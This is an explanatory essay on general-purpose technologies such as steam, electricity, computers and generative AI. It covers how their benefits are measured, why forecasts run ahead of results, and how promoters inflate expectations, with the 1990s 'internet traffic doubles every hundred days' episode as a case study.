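# Hype Cycles and the Gap Between Anticipated and Realised Benefits of General-Purpose Technologies

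## What general-purpose technologies are and how their benefits are counted

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. For all three, decades passed between the first excited forecasts and a clear effect on national output. Other technologies drew equally excited forecasts but never had much effect. Economists still disagree about whether artificial intelligence qualifies as a general-purpose technology, particularly generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. Comparing forecasts with results requires a definition of the term and a way to measure the benefits, and economists have argued over both.

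The term "general-purpose technology" goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who thought that a few such technologies drove eras of growth. They identified two defining features, the potential for pervasive use across many sectors and "technological dynamism". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that this dynamism has to reach the industries that use the technology as well as the one that makes it. A better electric motor makes research more productive in the industries that buy motors, and their inventions give motor makers a reason to improve the motor again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this link "innovational complementarity". In their example, electric motors cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design more efficient factories.

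Somebody other than the motor's inventor had to devise the better factory and pay for it. Economists call such spending on new processes, skills, layouts and products complementary investment. A light bulb needs much less of it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the bulb as a contrast case. Productivity grows faster while people are buying bulbs, then growth falls back once everyone has them. Output per hour stays higher, but the bulb does not keep raising it. A general-purpose technology has longer-lived effects because it keeps leading to further inventions.

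### The dispute over the concept

In 1998, Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw set out four criteria for general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) lists them as wide scope for improvement, applicability across a broad range of uses, potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes, and strong complementarities with existing or possible new technologies.

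Lists built on these criteria grow quickly. Lipsey and his co-authors included the waterwheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. They preferred a hierarchy, in which Ford's assembly line and continuous chemical processing fall under electrification.

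In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field raised a different objection, that a technology's generality is a poor guide to its importance. The cotton gin did one job but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and changed very little. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to form one category. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer him with a longer list of six characteristics, one of which, the absence of close substitutes, rules out the pen. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, object that almost every technology listed as general-purpose has substitutes, pointing out that the gas industry fought the electricity industry hard for household customers in the 1930s. Bekar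 and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of degree and that there will always be near misses.

The more serious difficulty in judging a new technology is that its status may be clear only in hindsight. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but exactly when is open to argument. Anyone who used the label in 1950 would have been making a forecast. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, but when Bekar and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet made them efficient enough to be widely adopted.

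Calling a technology general-purpose does not guarantee that it will produce growth. Some economists include a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition. Bekar and colleagues do not, citing the laser, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all rely on but which fitted into the existing economy without a large change in the statistics. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, gives them some support using electricity, the best-known example. It compares the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century and finds no general productivity boost, with gains varying widely between countries. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, describe AI as a general-purpose technology, while Agrawal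 and colleagues leave the question open. Even if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, that does not establish how large AI's benefits will be or when they will arrive.

### Labour productivity, capital deepening and TFP

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more capital, such as equipment, for each hour they work, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the same hours and equipment produce more than before, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists don't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting from output growth the part that growth in capital and labour can explain. Because TFP growth is whatever remains, Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

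The subtraction is growth accounting. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, writes its basic equation as

ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − sK × ΔK/K − sL × ΔL/L

Here ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output, ΔK/K that of capital, ΔL/L that of labour and ΔA/A that of TFP. The weights sK and sL are the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. Using these shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that what a machine or worker earns reflects what each adds to output.

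Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%. Capital then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth in output and labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, which leaves 1.1 points as TFP growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows by about 2%. Capital per hour grows by about 3%, which contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of this growth, and TFP contributes the other 1.1.

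To measure how much one technology contributed to growth, economists divide capital into types. When Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel applied this method to computers in 2000, they gave hardware, software and telecoms equipment separate income shares and counted TFP growth in making that equipment as its own term. The arithmetic explains much of the disappointment with new technologies, because even rapid investment adds little to growth while the technology's income share is small. If a new kind of machine earns 1% of national income and its stock grows by 20% in a year, which is very fast, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. At an income share of 5%, the same increase adds a full point. The IMF (2025) says steam had a slow start because the sectors that used it were at first too small a part of the economy to affect total growth much.

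When a firm reorganises its work around the new machines and gets more out of everything it owns, the method counts the gain in the general TFP residual and does not attribute it to the machines. Crafts notes that economists dispute how large such spillovers from computing are, and whether they exist at all.

### Social saving

In the 1960s, Robert Fogel used a different measure, social saving, to study what railways had done for the American economy. Social saving is what a technology saves society compared with doing the same work by the next best means. It equals the old price minus the new price, multiplied by the quantity people buy at the new price. *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives an example in which a million people each pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10 without the innovation, so the social saving is $2 million.

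The figure is an upper bound, because some of the million buyers would not have bought at $10. If 600,000 would still have bought, they save $2 each, or $1.2 million. The other 400,000 valued the product at between $8 and $10, so they gain about $1 each on average, and the true benefit is nearer $1.6 million. The error grows as the price falls further. Leunig calculates that when demand rises in proportion as price falls, the true gain is 69% of the social saving if the price halves and only 26% if it drops to a tenth. In *Time is money* (2006), he had earlier estimated that passenger trains in England and Wales in 1912 produced a social saving of 14% of national income and a true gain to travellers of 6%.

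The size of the benefit also depends on the next best alternative. Railways saved little in countries that already had good canals and coastal shipping, but a great deal where people would otherwise have used carts on bad roads.

According to Crafts, growth accounting measures how much of the growth that happened came through the new technology, while social saving measures how much slower growth would have been without it. If railways had not been built, the money would have been invested elsewhere and earned a return, so social saving leaves out the ordinary return on railway capital and counts only the TFP part. Growth accounting counts both and gives a larger number for the same technology, so two economists can report very different benefits without either being wrong.

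### Three gaps between promise and result

Benefits can come later than people expected, they can be smaller, or they can go to other people.

Factories were slow to adopt electric power. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but by David and Wright's figures, electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. As examples of technologies whose benefits stayed smaller than promised, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and passenger jets, which no longer fly at supersonic speeds.

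Benefits that go to other people are easy to overlook, because the technology works and the statistics may even look good. British railways are the clearest example. Crafts reports estimates that railway investment returned about 15% a year to society as a whole and about 5% to the investors. Passengers and shippers received most of the gain because railway lines competed with each other and with coastal ships. In cotton textiles, foreign customers received much of the benefit of British inventions, because British mills typically exported about half of their output and the price of cotton goods relative to other goods fell from 6.3 in 1770 to 1.0 in 1841. Crafts cites a calculation by Knick Harley that puts the gain to Britain at a little over 11% of 1841 income, compared with 25% if the falling export price is ignored.

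Ten years of flat productivity figures could mean that a new technology's benefits are small or that they are still to come, so arguments about the technology usually depend on something other than the figures.

### Four explanations for high hopes and weak statistics

Brynjolfsson and colleagues faced this problem when they first presented their paper in 2017. Technology leaders were promising an age of intelligence, but American labour productivity had grown by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth had slowed similarly in 28 of 29 other countries. This combination of visible technical progress and weak productivity statistics is known as the productivity paradox, which economists first discussed for computers in the 1980s. The paper offers four explanations.

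**False hopes.** On this explanation, the optimists are wrong and the technology will never do much for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that history holds plenty of such cases, but deny that slow growth is evidence of one. In American data since 1948, productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next. When labour productivity grows one percentage point faster in one decade, it grows on average less than a tenth of a point faster in the next, and the relation explains under 1% of the variation. A slow decade therefore does not imply a slow future, but the weak relation gives no reason to expect faster growth either.

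The mismeasurement explanation holds that the benefits are already here but the statistics miss them. For example, people spend hours a day on phones and free online services that hardly register in national output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that statisticians missed benefits in earlier eras too. Mismeasurement can therefore explain a slowdown only if the omissions have grown, and several studies using different methods and data concluded that it was not the main cause.

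Under the redistribution explanation, a few firms capture the gains from a technology, and others waste resources trying to take those gains away or to keep rivals out. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is largely another's loss. The gap between the most productive firms and the average had also widened. But an unequal division of gains does not show that firms wasted enough to leave no overall gain.

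**Slow implementation** could explain why the hopes for a technology and the productivity statistics can both be right. Benefits take years to arrive because firms must first build up enough of the new equipment, then discover and pay for the complementary investments it needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour this explanation and later developed it into the productivity J-curve, in which uncounted investment makes productivity look lower than it is at first and higher than it is later.

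Their preferred explanation is also the one that suits promoters best, because it lets them defend any failing technology by asking for more time. It is credible only where firms are making the complementary investment and those that made it early are pulling ahead. The sections below test each of the four explanations, first against the older technologies and then against generative AI.

### When each technology arrived

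How long a technology took to deliver its benefits depends on the start date, which is partly a matter of choice. Bekar and colleagues accept that no single invention created electric power, though an earlier book of theirs gave great weight to the practical dynamo of 1867. Field held that the steam turbine was the critical step, which would move the start to the 1880s. For generative AI, the difficulty is choosing the end date, because millions of people took up ChatGPT within weeks of its release, while firms need far longer to reorganise their work around such a tool.

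| Technology | Invention | First commercial use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1712, Newcomen's engine; 1769, Watt's patent | 1712, pumping water from a coal mine | After about 1850, with high-pressure engines |
| Electricity | 1867, practical dynamo | 1882, Edison's Pearl Street station | 1920s, in American factories |
| Computers | 1945, ENIAC | 1951, first machines delivered to customers | By about 1990 |
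| Generative AI | 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2020, OpenAI sells access to its GPT-3 model | From late 2022 among individuals; still spreading through firms in 2026 |

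## Why new technologies are judged by their prospects

Well over a century passed between Newcomen's first steam engine and the wide use of steam power. During that time, anyone deciding whether to buy, improve or finance a steam engine had to consider what steam might do later as well as what it already did. This is a reasonable way to judge a young technology, though it leaves a lot of room for error. Early versions usually work badly, and nobody yet knows what the main uses will be.

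### Poor early versions and unknown uses

Most attempts at innovation fail, but the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, was more interested in the successes, because people failed to foresee their effects even after somebody had shown that they worked. Inventors misjudged their own inventions. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi expected shipping companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, and did not think of broadcasting. Howard Aiken, who helped pioneer the computer at Harvard, still thought of it as a scientific instrument in 1956, when he said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for preparing a department store's bills.

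New technologies are hard to judge partly because they start out primitive. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers in 1949, and Rosenberg thinks he may have been about right for the machines of the day. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was over 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at once. Watson's mistake was to overlook how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar mistake in 1940, when it dismissed the gas turbine for aircraft because it thought the engine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

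The value of an invention can also depend on another invention that does not exist yet, so it can't always be predicted by studying the first one alone. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The laser was of little use to a telephone company until good optical fibre was developed later. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

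Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose inventions that became important. Forecasts for such inventions will nearly always have been too low, while a collection of failed technologies would make forecasters look too optimistic. In his reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that people had plenty of imagination but imagined the wrong things. For example, many people in the mid-twentieth century expected space travel to be common by the 1990s.

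### What a fair bet looks like

Investors have to price a new technology before its uses are known, so they price its possibilities. Suppose a technology has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so 10 is a fair price. If investors buy ten such technologies for a total of 100, on average one succeeds and returns the 100. The other nine fail, and people will probably look back on the enthusiasm for them as hype, which is promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence of the time supports. The price of 10 was not inflated in this way, because it already allowed for a 90% chance of failure.

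Suppose that investors pay 30 for the same technology. They are acting as if it had a three in ten chance of success, but ten purchases will cost them 300 and return 100 on average. Their expectation is biased, but one failure won't reveal this, because failure is the most likely outcome whether the chance is one in ten or three in ten. Ten purchases are not much more informative. Even if the chance really were three in ten, there would be one success or none about 15% of the time. Fifty purchases would usually reveal the bias. Investors would need 15 successes to break even but would get five on average, and if the chance really were three in ten, they would get five or fewer less than 0.1% of the time.

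Forecast dates allow a similar test. If forecasters are unbiased, about as many of their predictions should turn out too early as too late. A single miss proves little, but a long run of misses in the same direction suggests bias.

Calculating expected value this way requires investors to know the odds, and Rosenberg denies that they do. He prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for the early years of a technology like the laser, when nobody has even a rough idea of the probabilities. If the payoff is 100, one investor may put the chance of success at one in twenty and another at one in five, giving values of 5 and 20, and no evidence available at the time will show which of them is right. Rosenberg sees this disagreement as an advantage because it leads people to explore different paths.

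He also favours small steps over large early commitments. Suppose a trial that settles whether the technology will work costs 2, and building it costs another 50. Investors who commit all 52 at the start lose 42 on average. If they pay for the trial and stop when it fails, they gain 3 on average, even though nine trials in ten fail. Spending on technologies that will probably fail can therefore make sense if investors are willing to stop after a failed trial.

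### When a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists of technology argue that expectations help to bring about a future, though not necessarily the expected one, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that an investor's guess has no effect on the outcome. Their field is called the sociology of expectations, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) wrote an editorial on it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), many ventures depend on promises for their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody has shown the product's practical value.

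Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 editorial, describes how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers say a technology could solve some problem. A ministry or company accepts the claim, puts the technology on its agenda and pays for work on it. The researchers then have to deliver, because they took the money on the strength of that claim. Rival companies and countries see the spending and join in, since they would look negligent if the technology worked and they had ignored it. By this stage many people's jobs and budgets depend on the promise, and anyone who doubts it in public has a lot to lose.

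Acting on a forecast sometimes makes it come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers came to use his prediction as a timetable. Each company expected its rivals and suppliers to keep to it, so each had to do the same. The prediction held for decades partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet it.

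The same pressure can keep money and people committed to a poor option. Rosenberg criticised the US government for concentrating so single-mindedly on nuclear power after the war that it neglected other sources of energy and ways of using less. He did not object to the investment itself, even though nuclear power ran into serious problems. When funding is concentrated on one option, the alternatives may look weak partly because nobody has paid to improve them.

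Forecasters will find it difficult to stand outside these expectations. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, van Lente points out that official forecasting exercises are only one source of expectations, and that many more circulate informally. Nik Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes academics too as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment" while taking part in the innovation they study. This literature consists mostly of case studies, which explain well why a promise is hard to withdraw but give little idea of how much extra money a typical promise attracts.

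### Technological presbyopia

Expectations about a technology can be wrong even when its promise is sound. The economic historian Paul David used the term "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, for a mistake about timing. People see clearly where an invention will lead but see the steps in between less clearly, so they expect its benefits too soon.

David's main comparison in *Computer and Dynamo* was between computers and the dynamo, or electric generator. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Anyone who foresaw the electric factory was right, but American factories took decades to make the change.

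An error about timing can be as expensive as an error about the result. An investor who wants 7% a year should pay about 51 today for a certain 100 in ten years' time. If the 100 will take twenty years to arrive, the fair price is about 26. An investor who is right about the technology but expects the payoff ten years too early therefore pays about twice what the investment is worth, and may well run out of money before the payoff arrives.

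David (1999), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that mistaken expectations, mismeasurement and slow implementation are likely to occur together while an economy moves to a new general-purpose technology, although economists often treat them as rival explanations of the productivity paradox. If he is right, inflated early forecasts are not evidence that the technology will disappoint in the end. They are not evidence that it will succeed either, because we can tell whether forecasters were right about the long run only after the long-run results are known.

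### Judging technologies by use

The historian David Edgerton judges technologies by their use rather than their prospects. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006) he argued that histories of technology dwell on inventions and their early years, when few people used them, and neglect the things most people relied on. The German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, moved many of its guns and supplies by horse. Corrugated iron has roofed much of the poor world but gets little attention from historians of innovation. For Edgerton, a technology's importance depends on how widely people use it and how much better it is than the alternatives, which is close to the reasoning behind social saving.

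Rosenberg found that old technologies often improve fastest when a new one threatens them. Between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron-hulled steamship appeared, builders of wooden sailing ships made some of their greatest advances and cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds. Gas lamps improved most soon after the electric light bulb arrived. Forecasters who compare a new technology with the current version of the old one will therefore tend to overstate the gain.

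Edgerton's standard suits historians better than investors. In 1712 there were very few steam engines to count, but someone still had to decide whether to build the next one. His argument still gives a practical reason to ask promoters for figures on use, since a striking demonstration is much easier to produce than a large number of people who rely on a technology every day.

### Amara's law

If presbyopia is common, forecasters should be too hopeful about the next few years. Roy Amara, the president of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, said in 1978 that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The idea was already familiar. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a similar sentence "a modern maxim" (Futility Closet, *Amara's Law*, 2026). His version contrasted one year with five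 or ten, and one that Bill Gates wrote in 1996 contrasted two years with ten. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, traces similar phrases back to the 1960s.

The economist Shane Greenstein explains both halves of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). In the short run, designers underestimate the friction a product meets outside the laboratory, such as purchasing rules, staff training and settled routines. For example, the company VideaHealth built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they bought the product for its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this only by visiting dentists and watching what they needed.

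Greenstein argues that forecasters miss how many separate changes build on each other over the long run. When the music-sharing service Napster was disrupting the record industry, an observer could reasonably have concluded that digital music had been a disappointment. Over the next two decades, companies combined licensing deals, subscriptions, smartphones and streaming. Greenstein thinks nobody could have predicted the result, because the necessary knowledge did not exist in any one place.

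### The record of technology forecasts

These explanations are plausible, but Greenstein chose the examples for them knowing how things turned out. A better test is to check every forecast in a large set of old ones, good and bad. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This counts against the first half of Amara's law, at least for forecasts that researchers can check.

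Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the success rates from that study as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a prediction made in 2000 for 2010 allowed any date between 2007 and 2013. Accuracy therefore fell even though longer forecasts had a wider margin for error. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. The finding about experts roughly fits David's idea of presbyopia.

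Studies like this have to leave out vague forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a companion study for the US Defense Department, whose analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. Promoters make many of the excluded claims, because a claim with no date or number can't be proved wrong. The even split between early and late errors may therefore not hold for promotional forecasts.

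The best-known set of long-range forecasts gives even less support to Amara's law. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by the year 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that more than half had not happened by then. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but in every other field half or fewer were. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation, notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates, and that about 45% came true. It adds that the book is ambiguous about how far they meant the list as a forecast. Even so, their errors over 33 years were mostly overestimates, whereas Amara's law predicts underestimates.

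However, scoring a list of 100 forecasts does not measure what its compilers failed to think of. Kahn and Wiener's score would have been the same if they had missed the most important invention of the century. Long-run underestimates probably consist largely of such omissions.

Measured trends avoid that problem because researchers can compare the forecast path with the actual one, but the results conflict. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tests forecasts that extend past trends and finds that progress over longer periods tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds the opposite for adoption. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and forecasters fit such a curve to early data to estimate the final level. The standard method's estimate is too low, and this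 can persist even when 30% of the curve is already visible. Energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting carbon emissions. But Wagenvoort's collection of 120 historical growth paths includes only technologies with a complete S-curve, so it provides little evidence about the ones that stalled.

Kott and Perconti give the most encouraging evidence for long-range forecasting. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. The scientists rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall. But a forecast counted as correct if the technology existed as a tested system, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. A forecaster can easily meet that standard while being badly wrong about how widely a technology is used, which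 was Edgerton's concern, or about its effect, which was Amara's.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes from existing research that there is very little to learn from past forecasts. Many are too vague to judge. A 1964 prediction put "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell a bold guess from a confident one, and few forecasters had much reason to care whether they were right. Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it found those results hard to learn from as well.

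On this record, Amara's law fits technologies that succeeded better than it fits technologies in general, so it is a poor argument for one whose success is still uncertain. It may also combine the errors of two different groups. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impression, without a count, that educated common opinion almost always underestimates what will become technically possible, while self-described futurists judge this much better but often expect it too soon. If so, the people who overestimate the short run are often not the ones who underestimate the long run.

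## How promoters raise expectations

Many people who repeat an inflated forecast gain from it, even if the forecaster does not. It can bring them money, customers, readers or votes, so they have little reason to check it. Most of them do not need to lie. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Andrew Odlyzko (2010) wrote of his own industry that "few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions".

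### Who gains from a high forecast

Founders have to sell a product that barely works or does not exist yet, and a higher forecast raises the price investors will pay for a share of the company. Venture capitalists who have already invested also profit if the next investors pay more. Investors can protect themselves by paying in stages and asking for results at each stage. Fraud law also protects them, although it deals more easily with false statements about the present than with optimistic ones about the future.

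Vendors gain sales by raising expectations, but lose them when customers try the product and do not buy it again. This check works well for machine tools but badly for software that advises doctors, because a hospital may take years to find out whether its patients did better.

Consultancies sell advice on how to respond to change, so they gain when clients believe that change is coming fast. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the number of business consultants has grown fivefold since 1970. It criticises the McKinsey Global Institute for extrapolating from the claimed success of two Alphabet companies, DeepMind and Nest Labs, to a 10% cut in energy use in the United Kingdom and other countries. Frequent errors could damage a consultancy's reputation, but clients rarely check ten-year-old forecasts.

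Researchers who raise expectations gain grants, and universities gain students and publicity. The best evidence on university press offices comes from health research. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described. They judged that 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and that 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect. When a release overstated a cause, 81% of the news stories about it did so too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases misled reporters. But it found little sign that exaggerated releases won more coverage, so universities could probably stop exaggerating without losing much. The study didn't cover engineering, which press offices may treat differently.

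Journalists gain readers with bold predictions, such as the 2018 BBC headline "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car". Online advertisers now also pay for articles that look like independent news. Editors and rival reporters are supposed to catch mistakes, but journalists exposed both cases described below only after years of coverage that repeated the promoters' claims.

Governments want growth and do not want to fall behind other countries. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and an article in Issues in Science and Technology says this helped justify more than $20 billion of public money. The article reports that the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted nanomaterials, was far below $5 billion in 2019. The comparison is not quite fair, because those materials are only part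 of nanotechnology. Sceptics can also misjudge a technology. The article counted electric cars among the overhyped technologies, but by 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide.

Critics can also be part of the chain. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims and objects only to the consequences. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the sales pitch. Critics gain audiences and research grants this way, and they may neglect duller problems. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's complaint that academics who denounce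 the harms of technology often study "emerging" technologies that few people use yet. However, the word is easily misused to dismiss alarming claims about new technologies, which may be true.

### How they do it

In a staged demonstration, the promoter chooses the task. According to a 2019 article quoted in Language Log's *Ouch*, IBM built what it called an "immersion room" at the Manhattan headquarters of its Watson division, where visitors sat on swivelling stools while graphics flashed around them. The demonstration could not show them how Watson would handle a badly written medical record.

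Forecasts of market size usually multiply a small observation by a large number. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* quotes an account of the British "traffic takers" of the 1840s, whom railway promoters paid to estimate future business. One went to a country fair, counted the sheep, and assumed there would be as many every day of the year. He then doubled or trebled the figure for "development", and concluded that sheep alone would earn the line a return of 15%.

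Promoters also select success stories. Good statistics are often missing for a new technology, so examples fill the gap, and people rarely collect examples of failure. Relabelling is another technique, and it gives a new technology the customers of an old one. Explorys, a health data company founded in 2009, already had dozens of customers when IBM bought it in 2015 and made it part of Watson Health, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Happened to Watson Health?*

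### Internet traffic and the hundred days

In the late 1990s telecoms companies, bankers and officials believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The figure came from UUNet, the internet arm of the telecoms company WorldCom. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the first formal mention to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

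The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days gained authority as others repeated it. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 report for the US Commerce Department by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, gave it once as an estimate by UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary. Near the front, the report stated it as fact, on the same page as a warning that reliable statistics were hard to find. The Associated Press then repeated the claim with the attribution "the government said". Dreazen later found that WorldCom was the only source for the claim in the reports by the Commerce Department and the telecoms regulator.

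If Internet traffic doubled every hundred days, it would grow about 12.5-fold in a year. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), who both worked at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated that it was only about doubling each year. They had to rely on indirect evidence. The National Science Foundation had published traffic figures for the main US network, which it funded until the end of 1994, but the companies that took over mostly kept theirs secret.

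The claim about traffic growth was right for about two years. Odlyzko estimates that US backbone networks carried 16 terabytes in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, close to a hundredfold increase. Growth then fell back to its old rate, and traffic in December 2000 was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes, but people kept quoting the earlier growth figure.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* tests the claim that traffic was doubling every three months, using arithmetic anyone could have done. At that rate, traffic would have grown nearly 17 million times from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

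Still, the claim persuaded people who were building networks. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand. The effect on planning was enormous, because the internet was still a small part of the whole. Odlyzko gives these figures for US long-distance networks at the end of 1997:

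| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% |
| Internet | 10% | 100% |

If those rates last for four years, total demand becomes

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 0.7 + 1.7 + 1.6 = 4.0

times its 1997 level. That agrees with Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same four years companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment multiplied what each fibre could carry by 100, so potential capacity grew about 500 times. On the false figure, the internet alone would have needed about 2,500 times the capacity of the whole 1997 network. Anyone who believed it would have thought a 500-fold expansion was cautious.

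Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use after the crash, when most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. The claim was not solely to blame. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the telecoms regulator, told him that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks, and more than a dozen of them were competing for the same customers with easily raised money.

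It is also unclear how far anyone meant to deceive. WorldCom said that the number referred to the capacity of its own network. Odlyzko (2010) largely accepts that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another WorldCom executive, meant capacity. He found a 1998 conference exchange in which a questioner asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither noticed the mismatch. But in September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet usage itself had doubled every three months for five years, which was false whatever his intent.

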